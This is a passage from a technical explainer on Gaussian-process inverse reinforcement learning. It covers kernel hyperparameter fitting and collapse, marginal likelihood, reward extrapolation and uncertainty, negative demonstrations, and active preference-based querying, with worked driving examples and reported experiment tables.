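3. Calculate the reward of every state, $r = K_{ru}^\top K^{-1}u$.
4. Solve for the soft policy under that reward.
5. Calculate the objective and its gradient with respect to $u$ and every hyperparameter.
6. Update all the unknowns with a step of L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that uses recent gradients to estimate how the objective curves. Return to step 2 until the objective stops improving.
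7. Repeat the whole process from other random starting values and keep the solution with the highest objective.

Cai suggests starting each length scale near the median distance between data points along that feature, so a median distance of 2 gives a starting weight of 1/4. Optimising the logarithms of the weights keeps the weights positive and makes it easier to cover several orders of magnitude. Bajgar and colleagues also use an ARD kernel as a prior on rewards. They set its overall standard deviation by hand, at 50 for a simulated lunar lander and 1 for highway driving, to match the rough size of the rewards in each task. Setting it this way is possible on a benchmark with a known reward, but harder with human demonstrations.

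For each demonstrated step, the derivative of the demonstration term with respect to a state's reward is the expected discounted count of visits to that state after the demonstrated action, minus the expected count if the soft policy chooses the action. Let $d$ be the vector of these differences, summed over all the steps. If the two destinations have equal rewards, the expected count under the soft policy is five for each, so $d = (4, -4)$. The optimiser therefore raises the first reward and lowers the second.

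The gradient of the whole objective with respect to $u$ is $K^{-1}(K_{ru}d - u)$, so at a solution

$$u = K_{ru}\,d$$

Each learned reward is a kernel-weighted sum of the excess visits over all states. This equation doesn't give $u$ directly, because $d$ depends on the soft policy, which depends on $u$. In the example with independent rewards, the fitted policy predicts 8.23 visits to the first destination. The excess is 0.77, so the two rewards are 0.77 and −0.77, which gives the gap of 1.54. The rewards in Qiao and Beling's preference-graph method satisfy an equation of the same form, with the gradient of that method's likelihood in place of $d$.

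With a fixed kernel, deterministic transitions, no discounting and paths of fixed length, the objective has a single peak as a function of $u$. Learning the hyperparameters as well removes this guarantee, and L-BFGS may stop at a local optimum.

### How the fit can collapse

If the two destinations differ on only one feature, the correlation $\rho$ between their rewards approaches 1 as that feature's weight falls towards zero. The table shows the best reward gap at each correlation and the resulting terms of the objective, excluding the hyperparameter prior. The determinant term is $-\tfrac12\log(1-\rho^2)$.

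| Correlation | Best gap | Demonstration term | Reward penalty | Determinant term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | −3.48 | −0.59 | 0.00 | −4.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.24 | −3.78 | −0.77 | 0.14 | −4.4 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | −6.63 | −0.15 | 1.96 | −4.8 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0008 | −6.93 | 0.00 | 4.26 | −2.7 |

The last row has the highest total, but its two rewards are almost equal and its soft policy is close to a coin toss. Ignoring the demonstrations lowers the first term to −6.93 at worst, the log probability of ten coin tosses. But the determinant term grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1, so it eventually outweighs any evidence from the demonstrations.

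Shrinking the variance $\beta$ has the same effect. Suppose there are 100 inducing points and the demonstrations contain 100 choices among five actions. A reward of zero everywhere has a log likelihood of −161, and no reward can have a log likelihood above 0. Reducing $\beta$ from 1 to 0.04 adds 161 to the determinant term, so at any smaller $\beta$ the zero reward scores higher than any reward with $\beta = 1$ and the same feature weights.

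In a poster on the method, Levine and colleagues explain that ordinary Gaussian-process regression avoids this problem because its data are fixed and it usually includes a noise term. If the two rewards in the example were observations of 1 and −1, a correlation of 0.9999 would make the reward penalty −10,000, far outweighing the 4.26 from the determinant. In GPIRL, the optimiser can avoid that penalty by shrinking $u$ to zero.

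### Input noise and the hyperparameter prior

Regression usually adds the noise variance to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, which stops the determinant from reaching zero. GPIRL learns noise-free rewards, so Levine and colleagues assume instead that the inducing points' positions in feature space are slightly uncertain. If each feature has noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared difference between two points grows by $2\sigma^2$ per feature. The kernel between two different points becomes

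$$k(x_i,x_j)=\beta\exp\left(-\tfrac12\sum_k\lambda_k(x_{ik}-x_{jk})^2-\sigma^2\sum_k\lambda_k\right)$$

They fixed $2\sigma^2$ at 0.01 because learning it made no significant difference. Without the noise, two points that differ only on features with zero weight would have a correlation of exactly 1, which would make the determinant term infinite. If the weights of the other features add up to 1, the noise lowers the correlation to 0.995 and the determinant term to 2.3.

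However, the effect of the noise is proportional to the weights, so it vanishes when all of them approach zero. It also does nothing to stop $\beta$ from shrinking. For these cases, Levine and colleagues add the term $-\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(K^{-2})$, which is minus half the sum of the squared entries of $K^{-1}$. They call those entries partial correlations, although true partial correlations are rescaled versions that stay between −1 and 1. The entries of $K^{-1}$ become infinite when one reward determines another exactly. For two points with variance 1,

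$$-\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(K^{-2})=-\tfrac12\left[\frac{1}{(1+\rho)^2}+\frac{1}{(1-\rho)^2}\right]$$

This penalty is −1 at a correlation of 0, about −2.2 at 0.5, −5,000 at 0.99 and $-5\times10^7$ at 0.9999. The last value far outweighs the gain of 4.26 from the determinant, so the sensible solution in the first row of the table now scores best. The penalty also discourages shrinking $\beta$, since going from 1 to 0.04 multiplies it by 625. The 2016 extension of GPIRL that Oh describes, which also learns from examples of what not to do, has the same term in its objective.

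But this term penalises similar inducing points even when the demonstrator doesn't care about the difference between them. Suppose the driver picks each destination five times, so the demonstrations give no reason to distinguish them. If the destinations are one unit apart on their only feature and $\beta$ is fixed at 1, GPIRL's objective is highest at a feature weight of about 2.5. If $\beta$ is learned as well, the best weight is still about 0.8. This effect largely disappears if another feature with a sizeable weight already separates the points. Near-duplicate points can inflate the feature weights, and also $\beta$, because a tenfold increase in $\beta$ cuts the penalty by a factor of 100.

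The last term, $-\sum_k\log(\lambda_k+1)$, makes the weights sparse. Its slope is $-1/(\lambda_k+1)$, which is −1 at a weight of zero but only −0.09 at a weight of 10. A weight therefore rises from zero only if doing so improves the rest of the objective by more than 1 per unit of weight. The penalty has little effect on weights that are already large. Raising a weight from 10 to 20 lowers the objective by 0.65, whereas a penalty equal to the sum of the weights would lower it by 10. Levine and colleagues report that many penalties are suitable but that this one gave the best results. If the optimiser works with the logarithms of the weights, an irrelevant feature's weight can get very close to zero but never reach it.

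### Averaging over the rewards

Qiao and Beling's preference-graph method separates the two problems. For given hyperparameters, it finds the most probable rewards $\hat r$ by solving a convex problem. It then scores the hyperparameters by the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed preferences averaged over the prior on rewards. An outer optimiser changes the hyperparameters and repeats both steps.

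This average has no closed form, so they use Laplace's method, which replaces the posterior over rewards with a Gaussian that has the same peak and the same curvature there. The result is

$$\log P(G\mid\theta)\approx\log P(G\mid\hat r)-\tfrac12\hat r^\top K^{-1}\hat r-\tfrac12\log\lvert I+K\Pi\rvert$$

where $G$ is the set of preference graphs, $\theta$ the hyperparameters and $K$ the kernel matrix for the rewards at the observed states. $\Pi$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log likelihood at $\hat r$, and measures how tightly the demonstrations constrain the rewards.

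The last term is the product of two factors. The height of the prior contributes $\lvert K\rvert^{-1/2}$, which grew without limit in GPIRL. The width of the posterior contributes $\lvert K^{-1}+\Pi\rvert^{-1/2}$, which shrinks as the kernel does. The product is $\lvert I+K\Pi\rvert^{-1/2}$, which approaches 1 as the variance goes to zero. Collapsing the kernel therefore gains nothing, because a narrower prior has a higher peak but covers fewer rewards.

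The same approximation works for the soft policy in the two-destination example. When the choices split nine to one, the approximate log marginal likelihood is −4.8, −5.1, −6.8 and −6.9 at correlations of 0, 0.5, 0.99 and 0.9999. It falls towards the value for a coin toss as the correlation rises, so the likelihood favours distinguishing the destinations. With five choices each way, it is −7.8 at a correlation of 0 and −6.9 near 1, so it favours ignoring the feature, whereas GPIRL's objective gave that feature a weight.

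Joint maximisation can overfit the hyperparameters because it scores them by a single reward function. A kernel scores highly if one precisely tuned reward fits the demonstrations well, even if nearly all the other rewards it allows fit badly. For example, if a driver happened to slow down on the only three occasions when a motorcycle was near, a weight on motorcycles could look worthwhile. The marginal likelihood also counts the rewards under which motorcycles affect the driving in ways that the demonstrations contradict. Cai points out that the complexity penalty in ordinary ARD comes from averaging over the function. Maximising the likelihood over the function and the length scales together would drive the length scales to zero and fit the noise. GPIRL's prior on $u$ provides some protection, but much of the remaining protection comes from penalties that Levine and colleagues chose by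 hand.

Using Laplace's method in GPIRL would require second derivatives of the soft policy's likelihood. When outcomes depend on chance, that likelihood may also curve upward in some directions, which can leave the approximation undefined.

### What is known about Gaussian-process likelihoods

Maximizing the marginal likelihood has problems too, because it can make the model overconfident. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed*, Karvonen and Oates (2022) prove that, in regression without noise, the best-fitting length scale is infinite if all the observations differ from the prior mean by the same amount, and finite otherwise. For example, suppose there are two observations, both equal to 1. As their correlation approaches 1, the data-fit term rises to −0.5 while the determinant term grows without limit. The fitted model then predicts 1 everywhere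 with zero variance.

Small changes to nearly constant data can therefore cause large changes in the predictive distribution, which is what Karvonen and Oates mean by "ill-posed". Neither learning the variance at the same time nor using leave-one-out cross-validation fixes this. If the data equal the prior mean exactly, the likelihood also grows without bound as the variance shrinks to zero. This is the collapse in GPIRL with $u = 0$. In regression it happens only with unusual data, but in GPIRL the optimiser chooses $u$ and can move it to zero.

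Karvonen and Oates consider two remedies similar to those in GPIRL, noise and a prior on the length scale, and regard both as somewhat arbitrary. In their numerical test with three observations, assuming enough noise made the length scale infinite even when the data varied. A suitable prior keeps the length scale finite, but the choice of prior strongly affects the estimate. Another of their results supports ARD. If the inputs form a grid and the data do not change along one feature, the best length scale for that feature is infinite, so its weight is zero. Most of their proofs cover Matérn-type kernels, though they extend the basic result to the squared exponential with a single input.

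Averaging over the function doesn't rule out overfitting. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) points out that a prior concentrated around an overfitted solution can have a high marginal likelihood. According to *Sparse Gaussian Process Hyperparameters* (2022), kernels with many settings are prone to overfitting and local optima, and the marginal likelihood may have no clear maximum when data are sparse or noisy. Both problems could arise when fitting a reward with twenty feature weights to a few demonstrations.

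Some changes to the weights may have no effect on the fit. *Isotropic Gaussian Processes Improve Vanilla Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026) shows that in regression, the likelihood depends on ARD length scales only through the distances between pairs of observed inputs. Four inputs form six pairs, so with 20 features there are at least 14 independent ways to change the weights without changing the kernel matrix. GPIRL has more distances to constrain the weights, because its reward also depends on those between inducing points and all the other states.

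### Recognising a failed fit

| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts reach different objectives or weights | Local optima | Run more restarts and distrust weights that differ among the best runs |
| All weights are near zero and the policy is nearly random | Collapse, or too few demonstrations to overcome the sparsity penalty | Check the hyperparameter prior and feature units, then restart with larger weights |
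| $\beta$ becomes very large | Near-duplicate inducing points | Remove the duplicates and refit |
| Warp centres barely move | The warp scales shrank too early | Start with wide scales and spread the starting centres over the feature's range |
| Held-out demonstrations become less probable as the objective rises | Overfitting | Use fewer features or a stronger sparsity penalty |

Comparing the fitted reward's score with that of random choice helps to detect a collapse. Random choice scores −161 in the example with 100 choices. If the fitted reward scores about the same, it explains almost nothing, however high the full objective is.

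Random restarts are the main defence against local optima. If one run has a 30% chance of finding the best solution, three independent runs have a 66% chance, and ten have a 97% chance but take about ten times as much computation as one. Cai recommends checking how much the final objective varies between runs, since a wide spread suggests that the reported weights depend on the starting point. For GPIRL, this comparison requires the same inducing points in every run, because they affect both the prior density of $u$ and the hyperparameter prior.

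The starting scale of the warped kernel also matters. In the earlier example, where the centre is stuck at five car-lengths and the threshold is at two, a scale of 1 instead of 0.1 would give the optimiser a usable signal, because moving the centre by 0.1 would change the warped value at the threshold by about 0.0045. The flat ends of the sigmoid can also bring back the determinant problem by making different distances almost identical after warping. Levine and colleagues therefore add a learned amount of input noise in those regions.

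## Predicting rewards in unvisited states and measuring uncertainty

GPIRL can predict the reward of a state on a road that the demonstrator never drove. It needs only the state's features, the inducing points with their fitted rewards $u$, and the kernel. The prediction is the posterior mean, $k_*^\top K^{-1}u$, the same formula that gave the rewards of the training states. It reflects the demonstrations near the inducing points, but only the prior far from them.

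### How the kernel extrapolates

Suppose there is one inducing point with a reward of 1, the overall variance $\beta$ is 1, and the only feature has a weight of 1. The table shows the prediction for states at increasing distances from that point.

| Distance | Predicted mean | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
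| 3 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

As distance grows, the variance returns to its prior value faster than the mean falls. At a distance of 1.18, the mean has halved and the variance is already 75% of its prior value.

As in the earlier example of speed and temperature, the feature weights determine which states count as far away. When a feature has a high weight, the predicted reward falls quickly with distance along that feature. With a weight of exactly zero, the predicted reward is 1 at any distance along the feature, and its variance is zero.

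Ignoring a feature can therefore give predictions a low variance that the data don't justify. Suppose every demonstration took place in dry weather. Nothing in the data then supports a weight on rain, and the sparsity penalty pushes that weight towards zero. The model predicts the same rewards on a wet road as on a dry one, with the same variance. A modeller can list the features that barely varied in the demonstrations and treat any prediction outside their observed range as a guess.

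Small differences on several relevant features also add up. With weights of 1, a difference of 1 on each of five features cuts the predicted reward to 0.08. So a new road can be unfamiliar even if each of its measurements is only slightly unusual.

A state may be unvisited because the demonstrator could have gone there and did not, which is evidence against it, or because the demonstrator never had the chance. In the earlier example of a driver choosing between two destinations, suppose the driver picks the first all ten times. With independent rewards and a variance of 1, the fitted rewards are 1.06 for the first destination and −1.06 for the second. A third destination that the driver never had the chance to choose, and that resembles neither of the others, gets a reward of 0. The model therefore ranks it between the other two, even though the demonstrations provide no evidence about it.

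### Where zero lies

Whether a reward of 0 is good or bad depends on the rewards of the other states, and the demonstrations do not determine their overall level. If every reward rises by $c$, then every $Q$ value and every soft value rises by $c/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, adding 1 to all rewards adds 10 to each. The soft policy depends only on $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, so it does not change. (This assumes that tasks never end, or that all paths have the same length. If some actions end a trip early, a higher constant makes long trips more attractive.)

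Observing demonstrators in different environments can resolve the other ambiguities in the reward, but *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that no set of observed policies can determine the additive constant.

In GPIRL, the zero-mean prior sets the level of the rewards. It penalises large rewards, so the method selects the rewards centred on zero from those that fit equally well. When the driver picks the first destination nine times out of ten, the fitted rewards are 0.77 and −0.77, though 5.77 and 4.23 would fit the ten choices just as well. The level matters only when a new map offers an unfamiliar third destination, whose predicted reward is 0 whatever the level of the other two. The table shows how often a soft policy would then choose the third destination.

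| Constant added to both known rewards | Known rewards | Chance of choosing the third destination |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.77 and 4.23 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 0.77 and −0.77 | 28% |
| −5 | −4.23 and −5.77 | 98% |

With this prior, the model predicts that an unfamiliar state is about as good as the average familiar one. This is often too optimistic because skilled demonstrators spend most of their time in good states. Suppose three familiar states have true rewards of 8, 9 and 10, and an unfamiliar state has a true reward of 0. If we ignore shrinkage, the model learns rewards of −1, 0 and 1 for the familiar states and predicts 0 for the unfamiliar one. A planner would then rank the unfamiliar state above the one whose true reward is 8. The problem is smaller when the new environment has a similar mix of features to the old one, as in the random grids Levine and colleagues used for testing.

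The prior does not always set the overall reward level. If some states in the training environment lie far from every inducing point, their rewards stay near the default of 0 for any $u$. Raising $u$ then makes states near the inducing points more attractive relative to these distant states, which changes the soft policy. The demonstrations therefore set the level, but only relative to the distant states.

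A modeller can also choose the level openly. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, first posted in 2025, does this for rewards that depend on the action as well as the state. Behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined for such rewards, so its method, GenPQR, requires one constraint per state:

$$\sum_a \mu(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) = g(s)$$

Here the modeller supplies both the weights $\mu$, which sum to 1 in each state, and the target $g$. Putting all the weight on "do nothing" and setting $g$ to 0 means that doing nothing is worth 0 everywhere. Equal weights with $g = 0$ make the rewards in each state average zero. Given the demonstrator's action probabilities $\pi$, GenPQR solves

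$$Q(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) - g(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \mu(a' \mid s')\,Q(s',a')$$

and then subtracts the $\mu$-weighted average of $Q$ in each state and adds $g$. The result is the only reward that both explains the behaviour and satisfies the constraint.

The paper also proves that, with fixed transition probabilities and a fixed discount factor, the difference in value between any two policies is the same under every normalisation. So even $\log \pi$, used directly as a reward, ranks policies correctly. The choice of normalisation matters when someone wants to interpret the reward itself, or changes the transitions or the discount factor, for example to predict behaviour on a new road.

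Measured rewards can replace the convention that one action has a known reward of zero. In one simulation with 20 actions, GenPQR used 2,500 trajectories of behaviour, and a separate data set of states and noisy rewards, without actions, to estimate $g$. With 5,000 trajectories in the second data set, the mean squared error of the learned reward was 0.210, compared with 0.443 under the zero-reward convention. With 100 trajectories, the two versions did about equally well.

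GPIRL's reward depends only on the state, so a constraint in every state would simply dictate the answer. Fixing the reward of one state is enough to set the level. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, do this through the kernel. They choose an anchor point $\bar{x}$, assume that its reward is 0, and use

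$$k(x,x') = e^{-\theta\lvert x-x'\rvert^2} - e^{-\theta\lvert x-\bar{x}\rvert^2 - \theta\lvert x'-\bar{x}\rvert^2}$$

where $\theta$ sets the length scale. This is the kernel of an ordinary Gaussian process after someone has observed a reward of 0 at the anchor. The variance there is zero, and far from the anchor the kernel behaves as usual.

With a zero-mean prior, the choice of anchor affects extrapolation, although Bıyık and colleagues treat it as arbitrary because any set of preferences is compatible with any anchor. If the anchor is the less popular of the two familiar destinations, its reward is 0, the other's is 1.24, and a soft policy chooses the unfamiliar third destination 18% of the time. If the anchor is the more popular one, its reward is 0, the other's is −1.24, and the policy chooses the third destination 44% of the time. The model always predicts that an unfamiliar state is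 as good as the anchor, so a cautious modeller should choose an anchor that is known to be poor.

### Using the variance

GPIRL does not use the variance in either fitting or prediction. Levine and colleagues suggested two ways later work could use it. A "conservative" policy could favor states whose rewards are high with some certainty and avoid those where the variance is large. In interactive training, the system could show the demonstrator which states have uncertain rewards and ask for more demonstrations there.

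The simplest conservative policy subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from each predicted reward. If the multiple is 1, the unfamiliar destination's reward drops from 0 to −1, and the chance of choosing it falls from 28% to 12%. On longer trips, however, penalizing each state separately can overstate the uncertainty. Suppose a route passes through ten unfamiliar states, each with a standard deviation of 1. Ignoring discounting, the total reward has a standard deviation of 3.2 if the ten rewards are independent and 10 if they are perfectly correlated, but separate penalties subtract 10 in both cases. A planner therefore also needs the covariances between rewards, which the Gaussian process provides.

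Covariances matter for a second reason. Two actions may each have a $Q$ value with a standard deviation of 10, yet if the correlation between them is 0.999, the gap has a standard deviation of only 0.45. The values are uncertain but the choice may not be. Bajgar and colleagues, whose method learns a distribution over $Q$ values, model the covariances explicitly for this reason. When they predict the demonstrator's actions, they divide the expected gap between two actions by

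$$\sqrt{1 + \tfrac{3}{\pi^2}\sigma^2}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gap and the demonstrator's consistency $\beta$ is 1. For a gap of exactly 2, the better action has a probability of 0.88. If the gap has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, the probability falls to 0.79.

Bajgar and colleagues use a neural network to produce the standard deviations, so these are not guaranteed to grow in unfamiliar states. In a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, the variance automatically returns to $\beta$ in such states. Bajgar and colleagues train their posterior only where they have data, and recommend adding states that the expert did not visit, such as those reached by the current learned policy. These states have no expert actions to fit, so the prior alone shapes the distribution there.

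Asking the demonstrator for help requires a rule for choosing the question. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces the idea to Manuel Lopes and colleagues, whose rule selects the state where the demonstrator's action probabilities are most uncertain. This can waste questions on states where the best action is already known. Suppose the probability of braking is between 0.55 and 0.95 in one state and between 0.4 and 0.6 in another. The rule selects the first state because its range is wider, even though braking is already known to be the better action there and the best action in the second state is still in doubt.

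High reward variance is also an imperfect guide to where new demonstrations would help. A demonstration that starts in an unfamiliar area and stays there shows which states the driver prefers within that area, but not how the area compares with the roads already covered. That comparison requires a demonstration in which the driver can choose between the two.

### Uncertainty about the fitted rewards

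The variance in the opening table treats the reward at the inducing point as known. In GPIRL, it is an estimate from a limited number of choices. If the uncertainty about $u$ has covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the variance of the reward at a new state is

$$\underbrace{k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top K^{-1} k_*}_{\text{distance from the inducing points}} + \underbrace{k_*^\top K^{-1}\,\Sigma\,K^{-1} k_*}_{\text{uncertainty about } u}$$

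GPIRL's formula contains only the first part, which is zero at every inducing point, even if the demonstrations included no useful choice there. This part also doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations if the kernel and inducing points stay the same.

We can estimate the second part for the two destinations with Laplace's method. The table shows the results for nine choices out of ten and ninety out of a hundred, assuming independent rewards with a prior variance of 1.

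| | Before any choices | 9 of 10 | 90 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated gap between the rewards | 0.00 | 1.54 | 2.09 |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Standard deviation of each reward | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Standard deviation of their average | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

More choices steadily reduce the uncertainty about the gap between the two rewards. The uncertainty about their average does not change, because the demonstrations contain no information about the overall level. Each reward includes that level, so its standard deviation can never fall below 0.71 in this example, however many trips the driver makes. GPIRL's formula would give both rewards a standard deviation of 0 after a single trip.

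Fitting the kernel adds uncertainty that neither part of the formula includes. In the earlier example, two police-distance features were equal in every demonstration, so the fit could put the weight on either one. Suppose the reward is 1 in one state, and a new state differs from it only by 2 in same-lane distance. The predicted reward for the new state is 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.99 if same-lane distance got the weight, and 1 with a standard deviation of 0 if the other feature did. A single fit gives only one of these predictions, and its standard deviation doesn't account for the other possible weighting. Running several restarts and comparing their predictions in the new environment can reveal this uncertainty with little extra work.

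Dilkas's variational method, a student project from 2019, is a direct attempt to supply the missing part by learning a Gaussian over $u$. It chooses the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of that Gaussian, along with the kernel settings, to maximise a lower bound on the log probability of the demonstrations:

$$\mathcal{L} = t^\top K_{ru}^\top K_{uu}^{-1}\mu \;-\; \mathbb{E}[v] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(u)\,\|\,p(u)\big)$$

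The vector $t$ counts how often the demonstrations visit each state, so the first term is the expected reward collected on the demonstrated paths. The second term subtracts the average of $v$. To compute $v$, we take the soft value of the current state minus the discounted expected soft value of the next state, and sum this difference over all steps. The first two terms together are the expected log likelihood under the soft policy. The third term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the approximate posterior $q(u)$ is from the prior $p(u)$.

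This objective does not need GPIRL's extra penalties to prevent collapse. If the prior variance shrinks towards zero, $\Sigma$ can shrink with it and the divergence falls to zero, but the bound then only approaches the log likelihood of a zero reward. Dilkas proves that differentiating inside the integral gives the derivative of the average soft value wherever that derivative exists. The proof relies on the fact that soft values cannot exceed the largest absolute reward plus the logarithm of the number of actions, all divided by $1-\gamma$. With rewards between −1 and 1, five actions and $\gamma = 0.9$, this limit is 26.

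The first experiment had three states and two single-step demonstrations, one from the first state and one from the third. Dilkas included one to three copies of each demonstration and compared the resulting covariances. A second experiment used ten states. The covariances did not reflect the amount of data.

That is a serious shortcoming in a measure of uncertainty, although the test was hard. Going from one copy to three is a small change, and the table above suggests that the variances of individual rewards would barely change even with much more data. The uncertainty about differences in reward between states should shrink, and a larger experiment could check that.

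Bajgar and colleagues point out a similar problem in a 2021 method by Chan and van der Schaar. The method learned a distribution over rewards but tied it to a single estimate of the $Q$ values, which made the variance of the rewards much too small. Conditioning on one fitted $u$ has the same effect in GPIRL.

### Demonstrations of what not to do

Expert demonstrations contain little information about states that experts avoid, and estimating the uncertainty there more accurately does not reduce it. For example, a good driver rarely shows how to recover from heading off the road. Lee, Choi and Oh (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, extend GPIRL to learn from people who demonstrate the wrong behaviour on purpose.

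Each demonstrator has a proficiency $l$ between −1 and +1, which the modeller supplies. The kernel between the rewards of two demonstrators is the ordinary ARD kernel multiplied by

$$\cos\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\lvert l_i - l_j\rvert\right)$$

Lee and colleagues keep GPIRL's deterministic approximation, so a demonstrator's reward is the expert's multiplied by a factor that depends on the demonstrator's proficiency. The expert has a proficiency of +1. For another expert the factor is 1, so both have the same reward. A proficiency of 0.5 gives a factor of 0.71, which describes someone with the expert's goals who acts somewhat more randomly. At a proficiency of 0 the factor is 0, and the demonstrations give no information about the expert's reward. At −1 the factor is −1, which reverses the sign of the reward.

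They tested the method on Levine and colleagues' objectworld, a grid scattered with coloured objects. The grid measured 32 by 32 cells, and the objects came in two colours. The reward was 1 near both colours, −2 near the first colour only, and 0 elsewhere. The negative demonstrations came from a policy that was optimal for the reversed reward. The table gives the expected value difference, averaged over eight runs. This is the true reward lost by following the optimal policy for the learned reward. All methods received the same total number of demonstrations.

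| Demonstrations | GPIRL, all positive | 10% negative | 30% negative | 50% negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 40 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 80 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 320 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 640 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

A modest share of negative demonstrations usually helped. When 10% or 30% of the demonstrations were negative, the loss was lower than GPIRL's for every dataset size up to 320 demonstrations, but at 50% it was lower for only three of the seven sizes. The loss at 50% also rose from 0.17 to 0.43 when the number of demonstrations doubled from 40 to 80, so eight runs are too few to settle small differences. GPIRL left little for negative demonstrations to improve, since all these losses are small compared with the linear maximum-entropy method's,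 which ranged from 13.5 to 18.3.

The method also makes the demanding assumption that a negative demonstrator, with a proficiency of −1, seeks out the worst states as skilfully as the expert seeks out the best. A learner who crashes by accident does not behave like that, and may do many things right before the crash. Lee and colleagues make this distinction and intend their method for deliberate bad examples, which are easy to produce in a simulator but harder to collect on a real road.

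### Asking for comparisons

Comparisons, in which a person sees two trajectories and says which is better, can cover states that no demonstrator would visit. Bıyık (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, introduced a method that fits a Gaussian-process reward to these answers and chooses which trajectories to ask about. One motive was that people find it hard to demonstrate tasks on a robot arm with many joints. Driving is easy to demonstrate, but Bıyık and colleagues cite evidence that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do themselves.

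The 2023 version assigns a reward to a whole trajectory based on a few features, such as its average speed and the smallest distance to another car. It models the probability that a person prefers one trajectory to another with the same probit function of the reward difference that Qiao and Beling used for pairs of actions. Laplace's method then gives an approximate posterior. The predictive covariance includes the uncertainty about the fitted rewards because the method averages over them instead of treating them as known.

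The next question is the one with the highest expected information gain:

$$H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_f\big[H(\text{answer} \mid f)\big]$$

$H$ is the entropy of the answer in bits, and $f$ is the reward function. The first term is large when the system cannot predict the answer. The second is large when the person would be unsure of the answer even if the reward were known exactly, so subtracting it rules out questions that compare trajectories with nearly equal rewards. If a question compares a trajectory with itself, both terms are 1 bit and the information gain is zero.

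After the driver's ten trips, asking the driver to compare the two known destinations would gain only about 0.07 bits if the noise parameter $\sigma$ in the probit is 1, because the driver will probably pick the first one again. Comparing the first destination with the unfamiliar third one would gain about 0.23 bits. This second question also addresses the missing level, because the answer places the new destination relative to the old ones. The answer does not determine the constant itself, but the constant no longer matters once all the relevant destinations have been compared.

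Bıyık and colleagues tested the method on ten people who taught a robot to play a version of mini-golf. Each person privately gave eight targets scores from 2 to 9. The robot did not know where the targets were and could vary only the speed and angle of its shot, which were also the features of the reward. Each person answered 15 questions for each of three methods, plus five random test questions. They then rated the best shot found by each method from 1 to 9. The table gives means and standard errors.

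| Reward model and questions | Test answers predicted correctly | Rating of the final shot |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 0.74 ± 0.04 | 6.9 ± 0.6 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 0.62 ± 0.06 | 5.1 ± 0.7 |
| Linear reward, chosen questions | 0.62 ± 0.07 | 3.4 ± 0.7 |

The accuracies come from only 50 test answers, so 0.74 against 0.62 means 37 correct predictions against 31. The ratings are stronger evidence. A linear reward in speed and angle is always highest at an extreme combination of the two, so the linear method could not aim at a target in the middle, however well the questions were chosen. With the Gaussian process, choosing the questions raised the rating by 1.8 points.

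In simulations where the true reward was linear, the Gaussian process also performed about as well as a linear model on a driving task with four features and a throwing task with two. It did worse on a swimming robot task with ten features, where it was still improving after 200 questions. A flexible model needs more data when there are many features, even if the true reward is simple.

The method also needed about 83 seconds to choose each question from a set of 1,000 trajectories. A faster variant takes 0.12 seconds because it always includes the trajectory that currently looks best and searches only for the other one. It found good trajectories with fewer questions on the driving and swimming tasks, because it did not compare two poor trajectories, but it learned the reward less well for other trajectories. The variant is therefore suitable for finding one good trajectory in a fixed setting,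 but not for learning a reward that has to work in new environments, where a currently poor option may become the best one.

Choosing questions by information gain has its own weakness when there are many features. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) studies devices such as exoskeletons, whose users can judge a control setting only after trying it. It models the reward as a Gaussian process over measured outcomes, such as the energy the user spends. A second model predicts the outcomes of untried settings. For each question, the user tries one new setting and compares it with the previous one.

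They simulated 30 users with eight outcomes each and counted how many questions it took to predict preferences with an error of 10%.

| How the system chose its questions | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| At random | 958 |
| By information gain | 563 |
| By Park and Collins's rule | 413 |

Choosing questions by information gain helped when there were few outcomes, but at the highest number tested it required more questions than random choice. Park and Collins attribute this to disagreement between "competing extrapolations in weakly constrained regions". Such regions are so common because correlation falls rapidly as differences add up. With eight relevant features, a difference of 1 on each reduces the correlation to 0.02, so most possible outcomes are practically unrelated to anything observed. Their rewards are all highly uncertain, so selecting questions by uncertainty can lead to repeated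 questions about remote cases that provide little useful information about the rest.

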